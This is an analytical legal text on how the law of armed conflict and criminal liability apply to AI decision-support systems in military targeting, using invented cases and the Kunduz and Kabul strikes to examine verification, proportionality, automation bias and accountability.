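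When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires the attacker to choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Software that ranks targets by military value alone may put a rocket store beside a block of flats just above an equally useful one in a quarry. A commander who works down the list from the top will attack the wrong one first. Showing the expected civilian harm next to each entry would let the commander see that there is a choice to make.

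*Cancelling or suspending.* An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, has special protection, or would involve excessive civilian harm. Unlike the duty to verify, this duty also applies to people who don't plan or decide on attacks, so a pilot or drone operator may have to act on it. An AI-DSS can make this harder. Suppose the commander approves the warehouse at a score of 0.94, and twenty minutes later, while the aircraft is on its way, new video lowers the score to 0.41. If the new score appears only on the screen of an analyst who has moved on to the next target, nobody who could stop the attack will see it. The headquarters needs an alert for when an approved target's score drops, and a named person to receive it.

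### Doubt about people and objects

If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a narrower rule for objects. If there is doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, a house or a school, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. This presumption probably covers a known flour store, but it is less clear whether it covers a warehouse whose ordinary use is unknown.

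Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. If any doubt were enough, few attacks would be lawful. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated that it understood the rule on persons to apply only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. One post in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, similarly argues that state practice has long allowed some attacks despite some doubt.

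Even on the British reading, a flag from an AI-DSS often leaves substantial doubt. In the illustrative town, about 73 of every 100 flagged buildings were civilian. If the flag is all that anyone knows about a house there, the commander has to presume that the house is civilian.

Software can also hide doubt from the people who are supposed to act on it. A program that has to label every building either "military" or "civilian" will give a firm label even to buildings it can barely classify. A third label, "unknown", would show the staff where the presumption applies. Similarly, if a system rates everyone in a city from 1 to 100 and the staff treat everyone above a cutoff of 70 as a fighter, whoever chose 70 decided how much doubt to tolerate about thousands of people. A senior commander with legal advice should make that choice, not the technician who configures the software.

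The American position changed in July 2023. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual had previously denied that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status, according to the Lieber Institute series. It had also argued that such a presumption could encourage defenders to mix fighters with civilians. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. It describes the presumption as the starting point for a good-faith judgment. The revision also added guidance on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). There appears to be no later edition.

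The American wording is broader than the Protocol's in one respect, since it covers all objects and not just those with a normal civilian use. But its effect depends heavily on how "indicates" is read. A lawyer could argue that a red mark on a screen is information indicating a military objective, so every flag from the software rebuts the presumption. That reading would leave the presumption with almost no effect in a headquarters that uses an AI-DSS. It is also hard to reconcile with the requirement of good faith, because an officer who knows that most flags in the town are wrong can't honestly treat one flag as showing that a building is military. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, thought that the changes were significant but created confusion about how to apply them. A judge advocate can reduce the confusion by writing down,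 before the operation, which outputs count as an indication and which only justify another look.

### The Rendulic case and the reasonable commander

Lawyers trace the standard for judging a commander's decision to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in the autumn of 1944. He expected Soviet troops to pursue him, so he ordered his men to evacuate the civilians of Finnmark and destroy houses and anything else that might help the pursuers. The pursuit he expected did not come. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that, in retrospect, there may well have been no military need for the destruction. But it judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time, and so acquitted him on that charge, though it convicted him of other crimes.

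The ruling protects honest mistakes, but only if the commander exercised judgment "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities". Later law made the test more objective. In the *Galić* case of 2003, judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

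The reasonable commander standard excludes hindsight. A commander who attacked on a guess isn't excused because soldiers later find rockets in the ruins, nor does finding flour there prove that the decision was unlawful. What counts as reasonable can change as knowledge spreads. In 2017, when Project Maven began, an officer might have been excused for not knowing that an image detector can fail in a new landscape. By 2026, after several public accounts of such failures, that ignorance is much harder to excuse.

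### A warning in another database

Suppose the task force's civil affairs office, which deals with local authorities and aid agencies, keeps a spreadsheet of clinics. It lists a vaccination clinic that opened on the upper floor of the warehouse in March. The AI-DSS doesn't search this spreadsheet, the targeting staff don't know it exists, and the commander approves a strike. Was this information reasonably available?

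Britain's 1998 statement refers to information from all sources that is reasonably available to commanders at the relevant time, so a warning can count even if it never reached the commander's screen. Wolf quotes a stricter standard that requires a commander to set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and direct forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets. That standard comes from a committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, so it is influential but not a court ruling.

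The same committee considered the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which three people died. American planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office, and the databases they used to check the target did not show the embassy's current location. The committee thought it inappropriate to hold the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible, because others had given them the wrong information. That conclusion concerned only individual criminal responsibility, so it did not establish that the organisation as a whole had taken every feasible precaution.

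Whether the warning about the clinic was reasonably available probably depends on whose conduct is being judged. A duty commander may have acted reasonably if they had five minutes to decide, asked for a check of the no-strike list and were told it was clear. The people who installed the software had weeks, and could have phoned each office in the headquarters, asked what lists it kept, and added the spreadsheet in a day. The warning was reasonably available to them, so leaving it out was a failure of precautions even if the commander's decision was defensible. If the only record had been in an ally's classified files and the ally had refused to share them, it would be difficult to call the warning available to anyone in the headquarters.

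An AI-DSS tends to raise the standard a commander must meet, because a force that has connected dozens of databases to find targets will struggle to explain why connecting one list of clinics was impracticable. Because the search is so broad, staff may also assume that the software has looked everywhere. A commander who knows that some lists are missing but doesn't have anyone check them by hand has a weak claim to have considered all the factors.

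### A test for lawful reliance

No treaty or court has adopted a test for relying on an AI-DSS. One way to apply the duty to verify and the reasonable commander standard to a recommendation is to consider four factors: how reliable the system has proved in similar conditions, whether any independent source confirms its output, how much time there is to check it, and whether any evidence points against it. The cases below are invented.

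| | Rocket launcher in the desert | Warehouse in the town | Lorry leaving a village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability in like conditions | In 300 trials in this desert, the system traced 290 rockets to within 50 metres of the launcher | Nobody has tested it in towns | Good results on similar roads |
| Independent confirmation | None | None: both reports come from one database entry | An intercepted call mentions this lorry |
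| Time to check | Seconds; rockets are landing on troops | A drone is free in 20 minutes, and nothing suggests that the rockets are about to move | Four minutes |
| Contrary signs | None; the area has no houses | The mill nearby has produced four false flags | One frame shows a red shape on the roof that may be a medical emblem |
| Reliance lawful? | Yes | No | Not until someone has looked again |

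The commander in the desert may rely on the software alone because the trials match the conditions, any delay would lead to soldiers' deaths, and nothing suggests that civilians are present. Independent confirmation would be better, but it isn't feasible in the time available, and the law doesn't require a second source for every attack.

Striking the warehouse now would be unlawful, because the only evidence is one untested flag and waiting 20 minutes would do little harm. Raising the score from 0.94 to 0.99 wouldn't help, since nobody knows what either number means in this town. A scout's report of rockets on the loading bay would change this conclusion, but urgency alone would not make the strike lawful.

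The lorry is the hardest case, because the general evidence is good but one detail contradicts it. Good test results can't show whether this lorry is an ambulance. Article 57 requires attackers to verify that a target has no special protection, and four minutes is enough for the drone to look at the roof. If the shape on the roof turns out to be a torn tarpaulin, the commander may attack, subject to proportionality. If cloud hides the roof, the safer advice is to let the lorry go, although some lawyers would accept an attack given strong evidence that it was carrying rockets to be fired within the hour.

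The factors can't simply be added up. A specific sign that the target is protected needs to be addressed separately, however well the system did in trials. The lack of a second source may matter little if the system did well in trials and the area is empty. The test leaves room for disagreement, as the word "feasible" does, but it is still useful because it shows the commander which fact would change the advice.

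### The dispute over speed

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that if a military chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves only seconds for verification, the time pressure doesn't excuse the missing checks, which remain a breach. The organisation campaigns against these systems and has called for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI. For the legal point, it cites Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), which examines the reported Israeli systems and argues that speed, system error and cognitive bias can distort human oversight. Article 57 doesn't mention self-imposed haste, so the argument depends on what "feasible" means.

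The opposing view also rests on the word "feasible". The accepted definition of feasibility includes military considerations, and attacks often succeed because they are fast. When it published the 2023 manual, the U.S. Department of Defense said that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they have. Every attacker chooses when to attack, so a rule that disregarded all time pressure created by that choice would forbid surprise attacks. A force that paused for half an hour to examine each air-defence radar could lose aircraft to the radars it had not yet examined.

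Wolf's stages offer a way to resolve this dispute, although he does not present them as an answer to it. He accepts that states may weigh the military disadvantage of slowing an operation. He also holds that choosing the method, such as fast software or slower human analysis, itself calls for feasible precautions. A lawyer can therefore ask about feasibility twice, once when the headquarters sets the pace of operations and again at the strike. A commander may have done everything possible in the ninety seconds available, but the headquarters may still have acted unlawfully by setting that limit.

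Whether urgency justifies a fast pace will often vary between targets in the same operation. Mobile launchers may escape or fire, so there is a good military reason to hit them in the first hours, but a warehouse will still be there the next day. If a headquarters puts both through one fast queue only because the software can process them together, urgency justifies the pace for the launchers but not for the warehouse. Orders, target quotas and messages about daily totals would help investigators establish why a headquarters chose its pace.

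### Whether a score can decide proportionality

Some developers might offer a single score that combines expected civilian deaths with the value of the target. Critics argue that the law doesn't allow a commander to delegate the proportionality judgment to such a score. Taylor Woodcock, whose research the Asser Institute (2023) summarises, concludes that current decision-support systems cannot make the contextual, value-based judgments that the rule requires. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that these systems may turn the assessment into a computation and push legal reasoning aside. She points to an earlier American practice, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which was the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer needed a superior's approval. Officers could easily come to treat the cut-off as permission to kill any smaller number of civilians.

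Armies have used collateral damage programs to estimate civilian deaths for decades, and few lawyers would want commanders to guess instead. These estimates are an input to the commander's judgment about proportionality, whereas a proportionality score would supply the conclusion.

Article 57 places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". With an AI-DSS, a person makes that decision by definition, so that person has to decide whether the harm would be excessive. Some lawyers read Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not that a human perform it, and they expect that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. People are inconsistent, and two commanders can reach different answers on identical facts. But even if the law comes to let other kinds of machine make this judgment, a person using an AI-DSS would still have to make it.

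A combined score also has a practical problem. To add civilian deaths and military advantage together, someone has to decide in advance how much of one offsets the other, such as how many civilian deaths destroying a rocket store would justify. That person has in effect judged every later strike without knowing whether the rockets are ready to fire or whether the enemy has run out of launchers. A commander who can justify the harm only by citing the score has not judged whether it is acceptable.

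A limited use of scores is easier to defend. Software could stop a strike or send it to a more senior officer when the estimated harm is high, as long as a low score never counts as approval.

### Ignoring a warning or declining a tool

The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that they took for a descending fighter, although their combat system's data correctly showed it climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Under the reasonable commander standard, a warning from software is part of the information available to the commander, like a warning from a scout. If an AI-DSS marks a warehouse as a clinic and the commander attacks without asking why, the commander can't justify the attack by saying that the system makes mistakes. The commander may reject the warning for a good reason, such as an analyst's finding that it refers to a building two streets away, but not out of habitual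 distrust.

It is less clear whether the law can require a commander to use an AI-DSS. Dorsey is mainly concerned with the risks but accepts that such tools can sometimes help protect civilians. Wolf sees no inherent reason why an AI-assisted method must produce more false positives than a manual one. If it produces fewer, the duty to choose the more accurate method where feasible favours the software. The phrase about using "available technical means" supports this argument.

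The closest comparison is with precision-guided bombs. The usual view is that the law doesn't oblige states to buy them or use them in every attack, but that a commander who has one to spare may have to use it when a cruder bomb would kill more civilians. Suppose a headquarters has a program, shown in testing to work, that compares target coordinates with a list of hospitals in ten seconds. Failing to run it would be very hard to defend. A commander can reasonably decline a tool that has no test results or that would take analysts away from a better check.

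A more accurate tool can also lead to more deaths in total if the force uses it to attack far more targets. A method with a 3% error rate makes 3 mistakes in 100 attacks, while one with a 1% error rate makes 10 in 1,000. The law applies to each attack separately, so the larger total doesn't by itself make any of them unlawful, but it weakens the claim that adopting the tool spared civilians.

### The responsibility of the state

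A state is responsible in international law for what its armed forces do, even if no court convicts anyone. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable, where the case demands it, to pay compensation for violations. The United States is not bound by Article 91, but it is a party to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which contains a similar rule. Buying the software from a company doesn't transfer this responsibility to the company.

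With an AI-DSS, many people may contribute to a single failure. For example, the testers may never have tried the system in a town, the database manager may have left out the clinics, and a staff officer may have set a pace that gave the analyst only twenty seconds to check the target. Perhaps none of them committed a crime, but together they failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Because they all acted for the same state, that failure is attributable to the state.

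In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft bombed a neighbourhood in the Ethiopian town of Mekele, hitting a school and killing dozens of civilians. A claims commission set up after the war between the two countries was not persuaded that Eritrea had targeted the civilians deliberately, but in 2004 it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its forces take every feasible precaution and still hit civilians by mistake. Many would say it does not. Others argue that an attack on a civilian object breaches the state's obligation even if the mistake was honest and reasonable, and that only the individuals involved are excused. The disagreement affects compensation, since on the first view the owner of the flour store has no legal claim.

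A state can pay compensation without accepting that it broke the law. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million to China for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and nobody stood trial.

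## Personal liability for trusting a recommendation too far

A strike can break the law of armed conflict without anyone committing a crime, because a criminal court can convict a person only if they did what the offence prohibits with the state of mind it requires.

Failing to take a feasible precaution is not in itself a war crime. It appears neither in Additional Protocol I's list of grave breaches, which states must prosecute, nor in the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Both treaties list attacks on civilians and attacks that cause them excessive harm, but those crimes depend on what the attacker knew or intended. If an officer bombs a flour store because the system identified it as a rocket store, it is not enough for a prosecutor to prove that the officer should have checked.

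Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, thinks this high bar for war crimes is right but says it creates a loophole for accidents. She proposes separate schemes to compensate civilians whether or not anyone is found guilty of a crime.

### What the attacker must have known or intended

Under Article 85 of the Protocol, it is a grave breach to "wilfully" make civilians the object of an attack that kills or seriously injures them. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, quoted by Crimes of War, interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness. A reckless person, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". Ordinary negligence, in which someone never thinks about the consequences, does not count as wilful.

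The Rome Statute is stricter. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. An attacker must know that the relevant circumstances exist, and must either mean to cause the result or be aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. In 2009, ICC judges held in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba that a defendant must have been close to certain that the result would follow. For the crime of attacking civilians, the attacker must also have intended civilians to be the object of the attack. Britain and Australia belong to the court, and although the United States and Israel do not, it can try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory.

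The case law that accepts recklessness comes mainly from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that shelled and sniped at Sarajevo, the judges held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, according to the ICTY's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003). Where the victims' status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed they were combatants. The tribunal's appeal judges later confirmed in the Strugar case, quoted by Case Matrix Network, that recklessness is enough.

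Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes the scope of this case law. Cox, a former US Army lawyer, points out that the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law cites a single tribunal case for its general rule on recklessness, which concerned a prison camp. The Galić judges relied on the Red Cross commentary. Cox concludes that recklessness is enough only in specific, limited conditions, and he calls the Galić line of cases "irreparably flawed". He also warns that a general recklessness standard would turn many accidents into war crimes.

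The circularity is a weakness, but it doesn't show that the commentary's reading of the Protocol is wrong. The warning about accidents is a reason to prefer a narrower rule, but it isn't evidence of what the rule is. A lawyer should tell a commander that some courts may convict for recklessness and that the ICC probably would not.

### When a mistake of fact is a defence

An officer who attacks civilians in the belief that they are fighters has made a mistake of fact. This is a defence under Article 32 of the Rome Statute if it means the officer lacked the required intent or knowledge. Coco explains that the mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable. However, the more unreasonable the belief, the more readily a court may infer that the officer didn't hold it. The mistake must also matter legally, so an officer who aims at one civilian and bombs another cannot rely on it.

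A machine's output supports this defence best when it matches what the officer claims to have believed and nothing in the file contradicted it. An officer has a believable account if they attacked because the screen showed a rocket launcher, the system had done well in similar terrain, and the analyst saw no sign of civilians. The account is weaker if the screen showed only "heavy night traffic" but the officer says the software had found rockets, or if the same file included a photograph of flour sacks.

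Under American military law, an honest mistake is a defence to a charge that requires specific intent or actual knowledge, but for most other offences the mistake must also have been reasonable. An officer who made an honest but unreasonable mistake could therefore have a defence to intentional murder but not to negligent homicide.

### Coco's argument about automation bias

Coco writes about people who supervise autonomous weapons. In one of his scenarios, a machine selects a target and waits for a person to authorise the attack. This also describes much of what happens with an AI-DSS.

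1. Approving the target can count as directing the attack, so the operator may have committed the physical part of the crime.
2. Under the Rome Statute, the prosecution must also prove that the operator knew the victims were civilians and meant to attack them.
3. An operator who overtrusts the machine believes its label. That belief usually rules out knowledge that the victims were civilians, and so rules out intent to attack them.
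4. A court could read "knowledge" to include wilful blindness, as the legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed. The ICC has not done so, and the operator might still lack the intent to attack civilians.
5. The crime of causing excessive harm is no easier to prove. The ICC's rules require the attacker to have actually judged the harm excessive, and someone who accepts a program's estimate without thought has probably made no such judgment.
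6. A recklessness standard would cover operators who foresaw that the machine might be wrong. It would not cover those whose bias stopped them from considering the possibility, unless the court counted risks they never noticed.
7. Negligence would cover them too, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed.

An operator who trusts the software completely therefore has a better defence than one who has doubts and approves the target anyway, which is uncomfortable. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider offences based on negligence, or even on strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind. These offences would carry lower sentences than intentional crimes. He also suggests requiring operators to explain in full why they approved a target.

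The third step is weaker than it looks because people can over-rely on a machine while knowing it makes mistakes. Coco himself notes that automation bias can be conscious. An analyst who says "it's often wrong here, but we haven't time" has recognised the risk, so a recklessness standard could apply. Psychological evidence that people in general overtrust machines doesn't establish what this analyst was thinking.

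Punishing negligence as a war crime also raises a fairness problem, which Coco mentions but leaves for others to resolve. The analyst who had twenty seconds for each target probably didn't choose that pace. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, warns that responsibility can fall mostly on junior people while senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge or control. A negligence offence limited to operators would make this worse.

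The threat of punishment might make people more careful. Coco cites early experiments in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions, though he adds that the finding is disputed. But fear of prosecution might also lead operators to hide near misses, which would leave the next commander with worse information about the system.

A different objection is that AI hasn't created much of an accountability gap. In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, the Canadian legal scholar Leah West (2024) argues that civilian deaths in war have never automatically meant that someone was criminally liable. She thinks a commander's liability should depend on whether they reasonably understood the system, authorised a use consistent with its purpose and the law, and responded properly if it failed or someone misused it. If the commander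 fell short on any of these and a war crime followed, she would hold them liable.

She is right that a bomb with a broken fin can also kill civilians without anyone committing a crime. But her test applies only once there has been a war crime, and a commander who failed to understand the software may have been only negligent. Her questions are more useful for deciding whether a commander did the job properly, which is a matter for military discipline.

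### One strike, three commanders

Suppose HAYRICK, the invented system in the briefing page, flags the warehouse with a score of 0.94. No other source supports the flag, and a drone will be free to check it in 20 minutes. The commander approves the strike at once, and the bomb kills six mill workers who were loading flour. The strike breached the duty to verify the target, whatever the commander was thinking, but criminal liability depends on the commander's state of mind.

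| | Knew the tool was unreliable there | Suspected it and did not ask | Never thought about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | She knew that about 73 of every 100 flags in the town were wrong | He had heard about the flour lorries and chose not to ring the test officer | He assumed that a red mark meant rockets |
| Attacking civilians under the Rome Statute | Hard to prove | Hard to prove | No |
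| The same crime where recklessness is enough | Strong case | Possible, depending on how serious his suspicion was | Probably not |
| US military offences | Wilful dereliction, perhaps involuntary manslaughter | Dereliction, perhaps a homicide offence | Dereliction through neglect, perhaps negligent homicide |

The first commander knew that the flag was probably wrong, but a 73 per cent chance of error falls short of the Rome Statute's standard of near certainty, and she may have hoped that this flag was one of the 27 per cent that were right. A court might still infer from her conduct that she didn't care who was inside, which would be strong evidence of recklessness.

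Her position would be worse if she had ordered strikes on every flagged building. With an error rate of 73 per cent, the chance that ten such strikes would all hit military buildings is about two in a million if the errors are unrelated. She would have known almost for certain that the order would kill civilians if the buildings were occupied. An officer who sets a policy of attacking based on flags alone may therefore be easier to prosecute than one who approves a single strike.

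The second commander's liability depends a great deal on why he didn't call. Wilful blindness is usually defined as realising that a fact is highly probable and avoiding confirming it in order to be able to deny knowing. He wouldn't meet that definition if he had only a vague worry on a busy night, but he would come much closer if he had sent the operations officer a message saying "don't call her, she'll only tell us to wait".

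Coco has the third commander in mind. If he really never considered that the mark might be wrong, he was at most negligent. But if he signed the HAYRICK page, which states the error rate and mentions the flour lorries, a court may not believe him.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for war crimes that their subordinates commit. Under the customary rule, which Leah West quotes from the Red Cross, superiors are liable if they "knew, or had reason to know" that subordinates were committing or about to commit such crimes and didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them. They are also liable if they fail to punish crimes that have already happened.

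Treaties word the knowledge requirement differently. Article 86 of the Protocol covers superiors who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a breach was coming. The Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted "reason to know" similarly. It required that information giving notice of a possible crime was available to the commander, but not that the commander had read it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers military commanders who "should have known", and the ICC judges in Bemba's case took this to require commanders to make a more active effort to find out.

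An AI-DSS isn't a subordinate, because the usual view is that only a person can commit the underlying crime. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias propose that a prohibited act by an autonomous cyber weapon should be enough to meet the underlying crime requirement, whether or not any person was to blame for it. Coco finds the idea attractive but notes that no court or state practice has supported it.

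A commander has a duty to supervise the analysts who approve the software's output, but can be liable under command responsibility only if those subordinates commit a crime. If an analyst approves the warehouse as a target because they honestly trust the software too much, there may be no war crime for the commander to prevent, and Coco doubts that the commander can then be liable on this basis. In a court that accepts recklessness as enough for a war crime, analysts who approve flags knowing that most are wrong may be committing crimes, so the doctrine could apply.

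The commander may learn of this habit from a log that shows 400 approvals and no rejections in a shift, or from a linguist's complaint that nobody opens the original intercepts. These are reasons to suspect careless checking, but not yet crimes. A damage assessment that shows dead mill workers gives more reason to suspect crimes, especially if the same analysts approve another building on the same kind of flag the next night. By then the commander has reason to know that unchecked approvals are killing civilians and that the analysts may no longer care.

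Reasonable measures at that point might include suspending the flags on buildings, requiring a second source and opening an investigation. A commander doesn't have to take every conceivable measure, as the ICC's appeal judges said when they acquitted Bemba in 2018. Just emailing a reminder to be careful would be hard to defend if the commander could have switched the flags off.

If the commander ordered the analysts to spend only twenty seconds on each target, a prosecutor could try to charge the commander directly for ordering the attacks, not just for negligent supervision. The prosecutor would then have to prove the commander's own intent or recklessness.

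Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that commanders cannot meet the "should have known" standard when autonomous systems carry out tasks within a mission. They want a test of reasonableness instead, supported by training broad enough for other commanders to judge what was reasonable. Their argument is less persuasive for an AI-DSS, because a person approves each target and the log can show how long each approval took.

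### Ignorance and the lawyer's warning

Ignorance of the system protects a commander most against the most serious charges, because someone who never learned that HAYRICK misidentifies lorries can't have knowingly accepted that risk. It offers less protection in military discipline, where failing to learn about a tool may itself be neglect. It also offers less if the commander avoided learning on purpose, since American courts, including military ones, can treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it.

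A lawyer's warning can remove this protection. Once the lawyer has said "HAYRICK has flagged that mill wrongly four times", the commander can't later claim not to have thought about the risk of error. If the commander strikes without another check, the warning becomes evidence of recklessness. A general remark that AI makes mistakes would prove much less, because everyone knows that and it isn't specific to the mill.

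The lawyer's warning doesn't settle whether the strike is lawful, because the lawyer may have the facts wrong. A commander who hears it and sends a scout has a better defence than one who never received it, because there is a record of a reasonable response. A commander may also reject the advice for a stated reason, such as a later report that soldiers are unloading rockets.

Refusing a briefing in order to stay ignorant is a poor way for commanders to protect themselves from liability, because the refusal is evidence of wilful blindness. It also leaves them without the facts they need to avoid killing the mill workers.

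A lawyer's advice of "no legal objection" helps show that the commander acted honestly, but it can't make an unlawful attack lawful, and a mistaken belief about the law is usually no defence. If the commander withheld the system's error rate from the lawyer, the advice may not help the commander's defence at all.

### Dereliction, homicide and administrative action

American military prosecutors normally charge their own troops with offences under the Uniform Code of Military Justice instead of with war crimes. The code has no general offence of command responsibility, so a supervisor's failure is more likely to lead to a charge of dereliction of duty.

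For dereliction, the prosecution must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it wilfully or through neglect. An order or a standard procedure can create the duty. The HAYRICK page could therefore matter at trial, because it tells the commander to get evidence from outside the system before striking a building in the town. The maximum confinement is three months for simple neglect, 18 months if the neglect caused death, and two years if the dereliction was wilful and caused death.

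Negligent homicide requires an unlawful killing through simple negligence, meaning less care than a reasonable person would have taken. The conduct must also have harmed good order and discipline or discredited the armed forces. The maximum sentence is three years' confinement. Involuntary manslaughter requires a culpable disregard for foreseeable consequences and carries up to ten years. A death resulting from a lawful attack isn't an unlawful killing, so a prosecutor would have to show that the attack lacked legal justification.

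Britain and Australia also have service offences for performing a duty negligently. In all three countries, a court would judge whether the accused took reasonable care given the conditions that night, including enemy fire.

Commanders more often deal with mistakes through administrative action, such as counselling, retraining, a letter of reprimand or removal from a post. Such action requires less proof than a conviction and no criminal state of mind. Filler gives the example of a ship's captain who loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she slept, because she was responsible for having a crew that could sail safely without her. A commander whose analysts approve every AI recommendation while he sleeps is in a similar position.

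### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Doctors Without Borders, killing 42 people. According to CENTCOM (2016), the crew had meant to attack an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away. Investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and concluded that nobody in the aircraft or the ground force knew the building was a hospital. They blamed human error, faulty equipment and procedures, fatigue and a high pace of operations.

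The American commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The investigation didn't find that these failures amounted to a war crime. CENTCOM explained that the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts", an explanation that omits the case law on recklessness. Cox recounts that Human Rights Watch had written to the defence secretary that serious violations committed recklessly are also war crimes.

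Investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant action. Campbell removed one officer from command and sent five people out of Afghanistan. Others received reprimands, counselling or retraining, and boards reviewed the flight certification of three aircrew. RFE/RL reported that nobody faced a court martial. Bangor Daily News' *Strike on Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan* (2016) explains that a reprimand can still damage a career, depending on its severity.

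The military also made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. It began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off so that crews would depend less on radio messages. That change may have done more than the reprimands to prevent a repeat.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed Zemerai Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. A bombing at the airport three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence indicated that more attacks were imminent.

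The strike cell was looking for a white Toyota Corolla, and one turned up at a suspected Islamic State location. Analysts followed its driver, Ahmadi, for about eight hours and came to believe the car carried a bomb. Jefferson Public Radio (2021) reports that he was loading a laptop. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that the operators also failed to notice a child just before the strike.

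Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the investigation and interviewed 29 people. He found no violation of law, but he did find execution errors, confirmation bias (reading new information as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that he described "an aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

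Said left individual accountability to the chain of command. The heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command recommended no discipline, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin endorsed their decisions, according to OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021).

The official summaries of these two strikes don't attribute either mistake to AI, but they show what is likely to happen after a mistaken strike that an AI-DSS recommended. The military used administrative measures where investigators found individual breaches, and punished nobody where they found a failure spread across many people. An AI-DSS spreads a decision across still more people, so cases in which nobody is punished may become more common.

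Outsiders can't easily judge whether either outcome was right, because the military investigated itself both times and the Kabul report is classified. The strike cell had eight hours of observation, far more time than the commander in The Cove's scenario had. Without the report, nobody outside can tell whether a feasible check during those hours would have shown who was in the car.

### The legal adviser's own exposure

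A lawyer who gives honest but mistaken advice, for example after missing an out-of-date entry in a target file, is unlikely to have committed a crime. To convict the lawyer of assisting a war crime, a prosecutor would generally have to prove that the lawyer knowingly helped it happen, and the Rome Statute requires that the lawyer meant to facilitate the crime. By contrast, in 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Rudolf Lehmann, who headed the legal department of the German high command, for his part in drafting criminal orders.

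A judge advocate who has a duty to review a file but approves it without opening it could face a charge of dereliction of duty. If the judge advocate then writes "full review completed", intending to deceive, they could also face a charge of making a false official statement. Even without a trial, the lawyer's armed service and licensing authority can discipline the lawyer for incompetence or dishonesty, which may end a legal career.

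A lawyer's best protection is an accurate note of what the review left out. The lawyer shouldn't soften that note, even though it may help convict the commander. A judge advocate who is under investigation also needs a separate lawyer, because the command's legal office represents the Army.

### Suppliers and acquisition officials

Crootof writes that military contractors are indemnified against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, ruling that American law doesn't allow such suits over combat activities.

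Outside combat, American contractors can often avoid liability for a design the government approved, provided they warned the government of any dangers they knew about that it did not. This gives them a reason to disclose known faults, and a lawyer can ask for those warnings in writing. A supplier that faked test results could face prosecution for fraud. An engineer who deliberately programmed a system to mark civilians for attack could be liable for a war crime.

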